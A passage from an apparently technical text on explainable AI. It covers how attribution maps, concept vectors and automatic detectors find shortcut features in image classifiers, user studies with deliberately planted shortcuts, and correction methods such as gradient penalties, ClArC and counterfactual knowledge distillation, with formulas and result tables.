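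Spectral clustering uses the matrix L = D − W, where W contains the similarities and D has each map's total similarity to the others on its diagonal. L has one zero eigenvalue for each group of maps that has no similarity to the maps outside it. For example, if maps 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1, as do maps 3 and 4, and all other similarities are 0, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If maps 2 and 3 instead have a similarity of 0.1, the eigenvalues are about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is exactly zero, but the large gap after the second still indicates two groups. Real maps are seldom completely separate, so SpRAy uses such gaps to find the number of groups.

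SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier used four strategies to recognise horses. One relied on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and similar surroundings, and two on the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. Clustering the photographs instead of the maps did not separate the tagged ones.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected maps by hand. The network accepts only square images, so they had extended each photograph by copying the pixels at its edge. In photographs of aeroplanes, this often produced smooth strips of sky, and one cluster of maps highlighted these strips. To confirm the shortcut, they filled the strips in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane" in aeroplane photographs, and random noise lowered it most. In photographs without aeroplanes,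 sky-blue strips raised the score. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes, so this shortcut was weaker than the horse tag.

SpRAy inherits the faults of the maps it clusters. For example, LRP's positive-only rule can highlight a tag that the later layers ignore, and SpRAy would then group these misleading maps into a distinct cluster. SpRAy also groups maps mainly by where the relevance lies, so it is better at finding a tag in a corner than a shortcut that affects the whole image, such as lighting.

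### Testing for a named concept

A developer who suspects that a network relies on a particular concept can use concept vectors to test whether the score is sensitive to it. Kim and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The developer collects images that show the concept, such as stripes, and random images that don't, and records one layer's activations for each image. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations for the concept.

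Let a(x) be the layer's activations for image x, and let h be the function that the remaining layers compute, so that the score is h(a(x)). The sensitivity of the score to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

the rate at which the score changes as the activations move in the direction of v. The TCAV score summarises this over all images of a class:

TCAV = (number of images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class).

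If stripes raise the score for "zebra" in 90 of 100 zebra photographs, their TCAV score is 0.9. Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation with different sets of random images and disregard a concept if its scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.

One weakness of TCAV is that its directional derivative is a gradient, so it is zero when the network's score has saturated. If we treat the two features in the original tag network as the layer's activations, the gradient at (1,1) is (0,0), so the tag's TCAV score among sick patients with the tag is 0.

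The choice of concept images can cause the opposite error. If all the tagged images come from sick patients and all the others from healthy ones, the classifier separates (1,1) from (0,0), and the concept vector is (0.71, 0.71). A sound network with the score x1 ignores the tag and has the gradient (1,0). S is still 0.71 for every image, so the tag gets a TCAV score of 1. The tagged and untagged images must therefore differ in the tag but not in the disease. One way to achieve this is to paste the tag onto X-rays of healthy patients. The concept vector then becomes (0,1), and S is correctly zero.

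### Newer automatic detectors

TCAV tests only concepts that someone has thought of. In January 2026, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, introduced a program called Detect that searches for influential features by creating and altering images. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator whose 9,088 internal channels tend to control separate visible properties, such as eyebrow height or lighting. Detect uses gradients to find the channels that most affect the score of the network under test. It then changes these channels one at a time and counts a channel as influential if

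|f(x′) − f(x)| > 0.4 × |f(x)|,

where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. A vision-language model compares the two images and judges whether the change is relevant to the task. If the task is to recognise glasses and only the eyebrows have changed, Detect counts the channel as spurious.

Chen, Weissl and Stocco applied Detect to two networks that recognise glasses in photographs of faces.

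| | ResNet-50 | SWAG vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test photographs | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Relevant influential channels | 68 | 39 |
| Spurious influential channels | 36 | 56 |
| Share that are relevant | 65% | 41% |

The two networks are almost equally accurate, but a much larger share of the transformer's influential channels was irrelevant to glasses. Its main spurious features included the width of the face and the lighting, while ResNet-50's included eyebrow height and clothing. These numbers are approximate because StyleGAN's channels do not separate properties perfectly. A change to the eyebrows may slightly alter the glasses too. A 40 percent fall in the score can also leave the prediction unchanged.

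Chen, Weissl and Stocco also tried SpRAy on the glasses task and found it unreliable. The eigenvalues suggested nine clusters, but the plot showed a mostly continuous cloud. Many maps highlighted the area around the eyes, which could mean that the network used either the glasses or the eyebrows. Any method that shows only location has this limitation. The test is weaker evidence for comparing the two detectors, because they had to write their own version of SpRAy and judged its clusters by eye, without a known list of shortcuts to find.

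On the glasses task, Detect took 1.3 seconds per image, compared with 97 seconds for Mimicry, a program that generates images close to the point where a network changes its answer. Detect's images were also more similar to the originals, scoring 0.73 against Mimicry's 0.42, where 1 means identical. Smaller changes make it easier to see which feature caused the network's answer to change, but the comparison does not measure how many shortcuts Detect finds.

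In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (September 2026), Chen, Li and Peng describe a search that needs neither a list of concepts nor a person to sort the maps. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of a vision transformer's computation with units that tend to represent recognisable concepts. Its weights show how strongly each concept feeds into later ones. For a given class, the search finds the concept that most influences the score, then looks for earlier concepts that connect strongly to it but are seldom active with it in images of the class. It found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which an earlier study had also identified as shortcuts.

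The connections carry information about what the network uses. In one test, Chen, Li and Peng replaced the activations of the ten most strongly connected concepts with their averages. Across 50 classes, the accuracy of a transformer trained on ImageNet fell from 70 to 44 percent, compared with 66 percent for randomly chosen concepts. They had multiplied each connection by how often the two concepts were active together. Without this adjustment, accuracy fell only to 60 percent, because unrelated concepts that are rarely active together can have a strong connection by accident. The search for shortcuts also looks for strong connections between concepts that are rarely active together, so some of the connections it flags may be accidental. Two successful examples do not show how often it flags accidental connections or how many shortcuts it misses.

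The method would probably miss the hospital tag, because in that example's data the tag appears in every X-ray of a sick patient and would count as a concept that properly belongs to the disease. Chen, Li and Peng reduce this risk by combining images from three collections, but to catch the tag, a developer would need X-rays from hospitals where sick patients' images don't have it.

### Confirming a suspected shortcut

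Suppose a developer runs SpRAy on a chest X-ray network and finds a cluster of maps that highlight a hospital tag. The developer hypothesizes that the network uses the tag as evidence of disease. If so, adding the tag to an X-ray should raise the score for "diseased", removing it should lower the score, or both. The developer should write down this prediction before testing it, and use different X-rays from those that led to the hypothesis.

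The developer should test both removing the tag and adding it. They can remove it by filling its place with the surrounding background, and add it by copying it onto an X-ray of a healthy patient. The table shows the results for four networks that all fit the data from the tag example perfectly. The last two rows assume that half of the patients are sick.

| Test | Either feature is enough | Both features are needed | Only the tag counts | Only the disease counts |
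|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the tag from a sick patient's X-ray | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Add the tag to a healthy patient's X-ray | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Accuracy without tags | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy with tags on all X-rays | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Removing the tag would not reveal the fault in the first network, and adding it would not reveal the fault in the second. Only the sound network is unaffected by both edits.

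On a real X-ray, any edit may change the score a little, so the developer needs control edits, such as pasting patches of the same size from elsewhere in the image. If r out of n control edits change the score by at least as much as the tag does, the probability of such a large effect by chance is about

(r + 1) / (n + 1).

With four such edits out of 1,000, this is 0.005. The developer should repeat the test on many X-rays and report both the average change in the score and how often the prediction changes. Both are necessary because a large change in the score may not change the prediction. One of the COVID-19 markers, for example, multiplied the predicted odds of disease by about a million, which was not quite enough to change the prediction.

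The next step is to measure accuracy on X-rays without the tag, preferably from a hospital that never used it. This exposes a network that cannot recognise the disease without the tag, but not the original tag network, which is wrong only about healthy patients with a tag. The developer therefore also needs tagged X-rays from healthy patients, and should calculate accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients with and without the tag. If no healthy patients have tags, the best substitute is to paste tags onto their X-rays. Where possible, the comparison should use X-rays from the same hospital, because a fall in accuracy at a new one could also come from different scanners or patients.

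## Experiments with deliberately planted bugs

When researchers plant a bug in a network, they know what an explanation should reveal, so they can test whether it does and whether people notice.

### Wolves and huskies

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a linear classifier on the photographs' features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, and "husky" otherwise.

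Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions. The classifier got eight right but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
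|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped, but almost half of the students had thought of the snow without them. The experiment also had no comparison group, so some students may have changed their minds just because they looked at the photographs twice.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) repeated the experiment with comparison groups and a stricter measure. Participants hired online studied photographs alongside a biased network's answers, then tried to predict its answers for new photographs without seeing any explanations. Half of the network's answers were wrong, so knowing the animals did not help. One group studied without explanations, and another saw a control map that marked visually striking areas without using the network. Two other tasks used two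 families of leaves that are hard to tell apart and two species of fox that an ImageNet network often confuses. Each task had about 240 participants, and the table shows how often they predicted the network's answer correctly in the last of three sessions.

| Map shown during study | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Control map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
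| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Gradient times input | 67.9% | 79.5% | 62.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three sessions, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the wolves and huskies. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. The rankings probably differ because Grad-CAM's coarse maps can show a snowy background but not the veins of a leaf. Results on the deletion test did not predict which maps would help people, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative.

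### Four kinds of bug

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted four bugs and tested more than a dozen attribution methods on each. Most of the tests used a small network that distinguished birds from dogs with 94 percent accuracy when trained normally.

For the first bug, they placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then classified pictures of the empty backgrounds with 97 percent accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut. They compared the maps with two versions of the correct answer. One version spread all the attribution over the background, and most methods had an SSIM of 0.44 to 0.70 with it. The other weighted the background by the method's own map of the empty scene, and the SSIM was 0.78 to 0.98.

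Adebayo and colleagues count this bug as detected, but the second comparison is lenient because part of each method's reference answer comes from the method itself. VarGrad did best on that comparison, scoring 0.98, but scored only 0.075 on the first. An almost entirely blank map could produce both scores.

For the second bug, they flipped 10 percent of the training labels. They compared the map of a mislabelled training image with the map of the same image from a network trained on its correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave almost no sign of the error. This is unsurprising, since a map of a bird can highlight the bird whether the label is "bird" or "dog". A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues suggested explaining the network's error on the image instead of the network's score, which would include the label in the calculation.

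The third bug reset the weights of VGG-16 layer by layer, starting from the output. Resetting the later layers hardly changed the explanations from guided backpropagation, deconvolution and several relevance-propagation rules, as expected for methods that lose information from those layers.

The last bug was in the inputs. Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, and compared the maps with those from a network trained on clothing. For gradients and integrated gradients, the SSIM was 0.57 to 0.70, but the rank correlation was within 0.003 of zero. Two maps can both show the outline of a shirt while the pixels inside it have a completely different order. A program could detect that difference only if it had the right network for comparison, and a person looking at the map would probably see nothing wrong.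 A few methods kept some of the order. Guided backpropagation, for example, had a rank correlation of 0.51 on the digit network.

### What the testers relied on

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs alongside a network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated whether the network was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

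Testers firmly rejected networks with a reset final layer, networks trained on entirely random labels, and a normal network applied to unfamiliar breeds. Their main reason was that the predictions were wrong. These bugs were therefore a poor test of the maps, since testers could find them without a map. Another reviewer of the paper noted that testers could give only one reason, which favours the more obvious one.

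The network with a background shortcut is more informative. Each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles, and the test photographs used the same backgrounds, so the predictions would usually have been right. These are the average ratings.

| Map | Normal network | Network with the background shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

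Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that people failed to identify defective models using attributions seems too strong for gradients and SmoothGrad. With these methods, the shortcut lowered testers' ratings by 1.5 and 1.8 points, and most testers said the map did not highlight what they expected. With integrated gradients, however, testers rated the faulty network slightly above the normal one. Because the study had no group without maps, part of the drop in ratings may have come from how odd the images looked, with beagles pasted into canyons.

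### Tags, stripes and blur

The 2020 tests made detection easier than it is in practice, because every image explained in the background test contained the shortcut and the researchers knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) considered an engineer who receives a network without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag.

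They trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognise dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared in only one class. To confirm that a network had learned it, they added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes and calculated

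spurious score = (images that move to the shortcut's class) / (images tested).

A network with a score above 0.85 counted as faulty. A normal network had to score below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut. They then used SSIM to measure three things:

- Known-shortcut detection compares the faulty network's map of an image containing the shortcut with an ideal map that marks only the shortcut. A high value is good.
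- Cause for concern compares the faulty and normal networks' maps of an image without the shortcut. A high value is bad, because the faulty network then looks normal.
- False alarm compares the two networks' maps of an image with the shortcut. A high value is bad, because the normal network then looks faulty.

The table gives the range across the three tasks.

| Measure and shortcut | Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
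|---|---|---|
| Known-shortcut detection, tag | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Known-shortcut detection, blur | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Cause for concern, blur | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |

The methods located the tag much better than the blur, and did about as well on the stripes as on the tag. A blurred background has no compact object for a map to highlight, and part of the evidence is missing detail.

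### Looking for an unknown shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that the maps give no sign of a shortcut when the image doesn't contain it. Their results support this only for guided backpropagation. On their scale, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and more than 0.75 is high. The other three methods scored 0.32 to 0.42 for the tag, so the maps they produced for the faulty and normal networks looked quite different.

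Those differences may still have nothing to do with the tag, because gradient maps are noisy and the maps of two normal networks trained from different random starting points could differ just as much. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks for each condition but do not report how similar the normal networks' maps were to each other. If that similarity was also about 0.37, the measure contains no information about the shortcut, but if it was 0.8, the maps do contain evidence that something is wrong.

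Even then, an engineer would need to recognise the warning without a normal network for comparison, which the tag example shows can be impossible. For a sick patient without a tag, (1,0), integrated gradients with baseline (0,0) gives attributions of (1,0) for both the faulty network and a sound network that uses only the disease. So their conclusion is plausible, although their measurements don't establish it.

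One remedy is to look at the training images. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, a network trained on data containing a planted red patch misclassified a sheep as a cow. Grad-CAM could not show the patch because the test photograph did not contain it. The paper's method instead found the training image that had most influenced the prediction and mapped which of its pixels mattered, and this map highlighted the patch.

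Another remedy is to examine many test images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides images into meaningful regions and summarises the attributions to each kind of region in a table. The method revealed planted shortcuts even when only a small fraction of the images contained them.

### Highlighting a tag that the network ignores

A map may also highlight the tag when the network does not rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues compared normal networks' maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. On the dog task, the normal network's gradient map had an SSIM of 0.76 with the ideal map, compared with 0.71 for the faulty network's, so the normal network appeared to rely on the tag slightly more.

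Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this more directly with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the data. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. They measured

relative importance = (average attribution in the watermark's area) / (average attribution over the whole image).

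With five attribution methods, the relative importance was around 2 when a test image had the watermark and around 1 when it didn't, regardless of the network's training data. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation, while whether it had been linked to the class or evenly distributed during training explained only 2 to 3 percent. Yet the network trained with the linked watermark did use the shortcut, since its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

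Clark and colleagues attribute the highlighting mainly to the watermark's brightness and sharp edges. They reversed the colour encoding so that darker pixels had larger values, without changing the pictures themselves. Some methods then gave the watermark's area less attribution with the watermark present than with it absent.

These maps may still be right about what affects the score. A network may have to process a watermark to recognize the animal behind it, and even the network trained without watermarks did slightly worse on watermarked images. But for debugging, the developer needs to know whether the network uses the watermark as evidence of a dog, and the maps hardly distinguish the network that does from those that don't. This also weakens the evidence from the horse classifier's map, although erasing and pasting the tag had separately confirmed that shortcut.

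Clark and colleagues also tested a diffuse shortcut by darkening half of the animal photographs and brightening half of the vehicle photographs. The network's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer indicated the class. Four of the five methods gave more attribution to lightness in brighter images, regardless of what the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, gave extra attribution to lightness in the altered images only for the network that had learned the shortcut.

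### Concepts and influential training images

False alarms were less of a problem for TCAV, which tests a concept that the developer names. In the 2022 study, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for them, and did not flag them in normal networks. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores of faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. A related program, ACE, finds candidate concepts by cutting images into segments, but this isolated the tag in only 25 percent of cases and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

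They also ranked training images by influence, which estimates how much the network's error on a test image would change if a training image had more or less weight. For a test image t and a training image i,

influence = −∇L(t) · H⁻¹∇L(i),

where L is the error, the gradients are taken with respect to the network's weights, and H contains the second derivatives of the average training error. Such estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so they computed them on a simpler model trained to imitate the original.

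If the test image contained the shortcut, the most influential training images for a faulty network tended to contain it too, even when the shortcut was a blur. But someone still had to choose such a test image and notice what the training images had in common. The influential images also came from the test image's own class more often in the faulty networks, which people might mistake for a sign of sound reasoning.

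Influence seems more promising for finding wrong labels, which attribution maps missed. In a small trial in the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues ranked training images by each image's influence on the model's error on that same image. They had to check an average of 11 percent of the training set to find a mislabelled image, compared with about half in a random order.

### Telling people what to look for

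In the 2022 study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as before. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible shortcuts. Within each group, people saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the predictions. These are the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
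|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who saw TCAV scores and knew about possible shortcuts rejected the faulty network. TCAV suits this situation because it gives a score for the suspected concept by name, while people using a saliency map have to judge whether a highlighted area matters.

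SmoothGrad helped somewhat, as people's median rating was one point lower for the faulty network than for the normal one, whether or not they knew about shortcuts. With predictions alone, the median did not fall. But a rating of 3 means undecided, and a company could easily release a network on that basis. Medians on a five-point scale also hide small differences.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* describes an experiment with artificial images in which people tried to identify the features that biased a classifier. They did no better with concept explanations or counterfactuals (altered images that change the classifier's output) than with no explanation.

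### Different users and different tasks

Medical experts aren't necessarily better than students at noticing a shortcut. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study from 2023 in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing failure. The clinicians worked in 13 US states, according to AHRQ PSNet's government summary *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

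The clinicians' accuracy without AI was about 73 percent. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when shown with heatmaps. Deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, lowered it by 11.3 points. The heatmaps for these models highlighted irrelevant features such as bone density but did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

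These clinicians knew far more about lungs than Ribeiro's students knew about wolves, but the students had studied machine learning and were asked to judge the classifier. The clinicians had to diagnose individual patients, and they could not tell from a strange heatmap how much less to trust the prediction. Even with an accurate model, heatmaps may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5 percent, but this gain was not significant.

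Showing similar training examples is a simple alternative to attribution maps. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which attribution maps were no more effective than the most similar training images. Any new kind of map should therefore have to do better than both similar training images and no explanation.

With text, laypeople can sometimes recognise a bad feature easily. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people hired online to choose between two versions of their classifier of messages about Christianity and atheism. The original relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and was 94.0 percent accurate on the usual test data but only 57.3 percent accurate on new websites. The second, trained after many such words were removed, was 88.6 percent accurate on the usual test data and 69.0 percent accurate on the new websites. After seeing explanations side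 by side, most people chose the second, despite its lower accuracy on the usual test data. The task required no knowledge of machine learning, but people knew they were looking for the better of two classifiers, which is easier than deciding whether a single one is faulty.

Attribution methods can also miss shortcuts in text. Bastings and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in text classifiers and found that the best method depended on the task, the shortcut and the data. People's expectations complicate such comparisons. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021), a study of reading comprehension, points out that people can predict a model's answer more easily when it matches what they already believe, so an explanation method may seem helpful merely because researchers tested it on a model that behaves as people expect.

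Recent studies suggest that people's trust in biased models depends on how explanations present the bias. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that people who better understood explanations of loan models trusted the biased models less. However, *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports that adding persuasive material to explanations increased people's support for discriminatory models.

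In November 2026, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* reported that people made fairer parole decisions when they received explanations about fairness along with a biased model's recommendations. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations to control the bias. The result suggests that people can act on information about a known bias, but the experiment did not test whether an explanation method can discover one.

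## Using explanations to correct a network

A developer who confirms that a network relies on a shortcut can collect better data and retrain it, but that data may not exist and retraining may be too expensive. Several methods instead use an explanation to guide the correction. They penalise unwanted gradients, suppress a concept inside the network, generate the missing training images, or edit the weights of one layer. These methods change the network for every future input, whereas correcting a concept in a bottleneck model changes only the answer for the current input.

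### Penalising gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let people mark input features that should not affect the output. For training example n, And is 1 if someone has marked feature d as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

prediction error + λ1 × [sum over all n and d of (And × ∂sn/∂xnd)²] + λ2 × (sum of squared weights),

where sn = log pn1 + ... + log pnK adds up the logarithms of the network's probabilities for the K classes. The middle term is large when small changes in the marked features would change the output.

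Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. The network was 55 percent accurate on the test images, compared with 96 percent for a network of the same design on ordinary digits. Marking the squares as irrelevant brought accuracy back to the ordinary level. If λ1 is too large, the network doesn't learn from the labels and its predictions are no better than chance. Validation accuracy can't guide the choice of λ1 if the validation images contain the same shortcut, so Ross and colleagues recommend making the prediction error and the penalty roughly equal in size.

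The tag example shows how the penalty can fail. Suppose a developer applies it directly to the score and marks the tag on every X-ray that has one. All of these X-rays are (1,1), where the score is saturated and its gradient is (0,0), so the penalty is zero and has no effect on training. To make the penalty nonzero, the developer would also have to mark where the tag would be on healthy patients' X-rays. These are (0,0), where the slope for the tag is 1, so each adds a penalty of 1.

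When nobody knows which features to mark, Ross and colleagues train one network, mark the features with the largest gradients, and train another network with a penalty on the gradients for those features. They repeat this to get several networks that use different evidence, and an expert can then choose among them. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition restored ordinary accuracy, although in some cases later networks started using the squares again.

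### Suppressing a concept inside the network

Nobody can mark the pixels of a shortcut such as overall brightness. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore represent the shortcut by a concept vector v in one layer's activations. Their method, projective class artifact compensation or P-ClArC, replaces the activations a of every image with

a′ = a + [v · (z − a)] × v,

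where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of images without the shortcut. This sets the activations along v to their usual level without the shortcut and leaves all other directions unchanged.

If we treat the two features of the tag example as the activations, the correct concept vector is (0,1). P-ClArC then turns (1,1) into (1,0) and (0,1) into (0,0), so the network gives the right answer for all four kinds of patient. But badly chosen concept images might give the vector (0.71, 0.71), which mixes the tag with the disease. With this vector and z = (0,0), P-ClArC turns (1,1) into (0,0), and the network classifies every patient as healthy.

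The usual way of finding a concept vector is to train a linear classifier, but this can give the wrong direction even with well-chosen images. Suppose a tag raises the value of one unit, and that unit shares random noise with another. The classifier can recognise the tag best by subtracting the second unit to cancel the noise, so its weights point along (0.71, −0.71), although the tag changes the activations along (1, 0). *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using the covariance between the activations and the presence of the concept. On VGG-16, with three planted shortcuts, its vectors had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9 with the average change in activations that the shortcut caused, compared with less than 0.6 for vectors from linear classifiers. Heatmaps of where the vectors responded looked equally sensible for both methods.

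P-ClArC also removes the concept for classes where it is legitimate evidence. Dreyer and colleagues developed a variant, RR-ClArC, that can target a single class. It trains the later layers further, with the added penalty

[∇(m1f1(a) + ... + mCfC(a)) · v]²,

where fk is the score for class k and mk sets how much that class counts. The earlier layers stay fixed, because changing them could move the concept to a different direction. This penalty is also zero at (1,1) in the tag example. But v applies to every image, so with v = (0,1) the healthy patients' X-rays each add a penalty of 1 without anyone marking pixels.

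### Adding counterfactual images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds examples that the training data lack. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) developed it further. An image generator alters each training image just enough to change the network's prediction. A teacher, such as a radiologist, then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image is a false counterfactual, and CFKD adds it to the training data with its original label.

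In the tag example, the generator can make the network classify a healthy patient, (0,0), as diseased by adding either the sign of disease, (1,0), or the tag, (0,1). The radiologist agrees that (1,0) is diseased but labels (0,1) healthy. The image with the tag is therefore added to the training data as "healthy", which supplies the case that was missing.

One round may not be enough, because a sound network with the score x1 fits the enlarged data, but so does a network that requires both features and would miss a sick patient without a tag. A second round would expose that fault. Removing the tag from (1,1) would change the network's answer, the radiologist would say the patient was still sick, and (1,0) would be added to the data as "diseased".

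Bender and colleagues decide when to stop by measuring feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals from validation images that the teacher accepts as true. CFKD depends on both the teacher's judgement and the image generator. In a test with artificial images, feedback from a person improved the network, while random feedback reduced its accuracy to chance. On one set of tissue images, CFKD raised accuracy from 55.3 to 78.7 percent with the generator that Bender and colleagues chose, but three older generators brought no improvement or made the network worse.

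### Comparing the corrections

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, published in April, compared these methods when data are scarce and the shortcut is strong. They used five data sets:

- Squares: the label is the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: the label is whether a person is smiling, and the shortcut is how opaque a watermark is.
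- Blond: the label is whether a person has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender.
- Hospitals: the label is whether tissue contains cancer, and the shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- Follicles: the label is the stage of an ovarian follicle, and the shortcut is its size.

Each data set has four groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut. Each of the first four data sets comes in two variants of 1,000 images. In one variant, the two groups where the shortcut gives the wrong answer have only ten images each. In the other, only one group is that small. The follicle data set has a single variant, with 1,507 images and at least 117 in each group, for a total of nine variants.

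The comparison includes two methods that don't use explanations. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, gives more weight during training to groups where the network has made large errors. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group. These two methods and both ClArC methods need labels that show which images contain the shortcut, and in the main comparison those labels were correct.

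The main measure is average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies. A network that relies entirely on the shortcut is right in two groups and wrong in the other two, so it scores 50 percent. The table gives the results on test images, in percent.

| Data | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two small groups | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
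| Squares, one small group | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, two small groups | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, one small group | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, two small groups | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, one small group | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Hospitals, two small groups | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
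| Hospitals, one small group | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Average | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD had the highest accuracy in six of the nine variants but did not improve results on the hospital data with one small group. Delzer and Bender could not find the reason. The generated images looked plausible to them, but they lacked the expertise in pathology to tell whether the images were correct.

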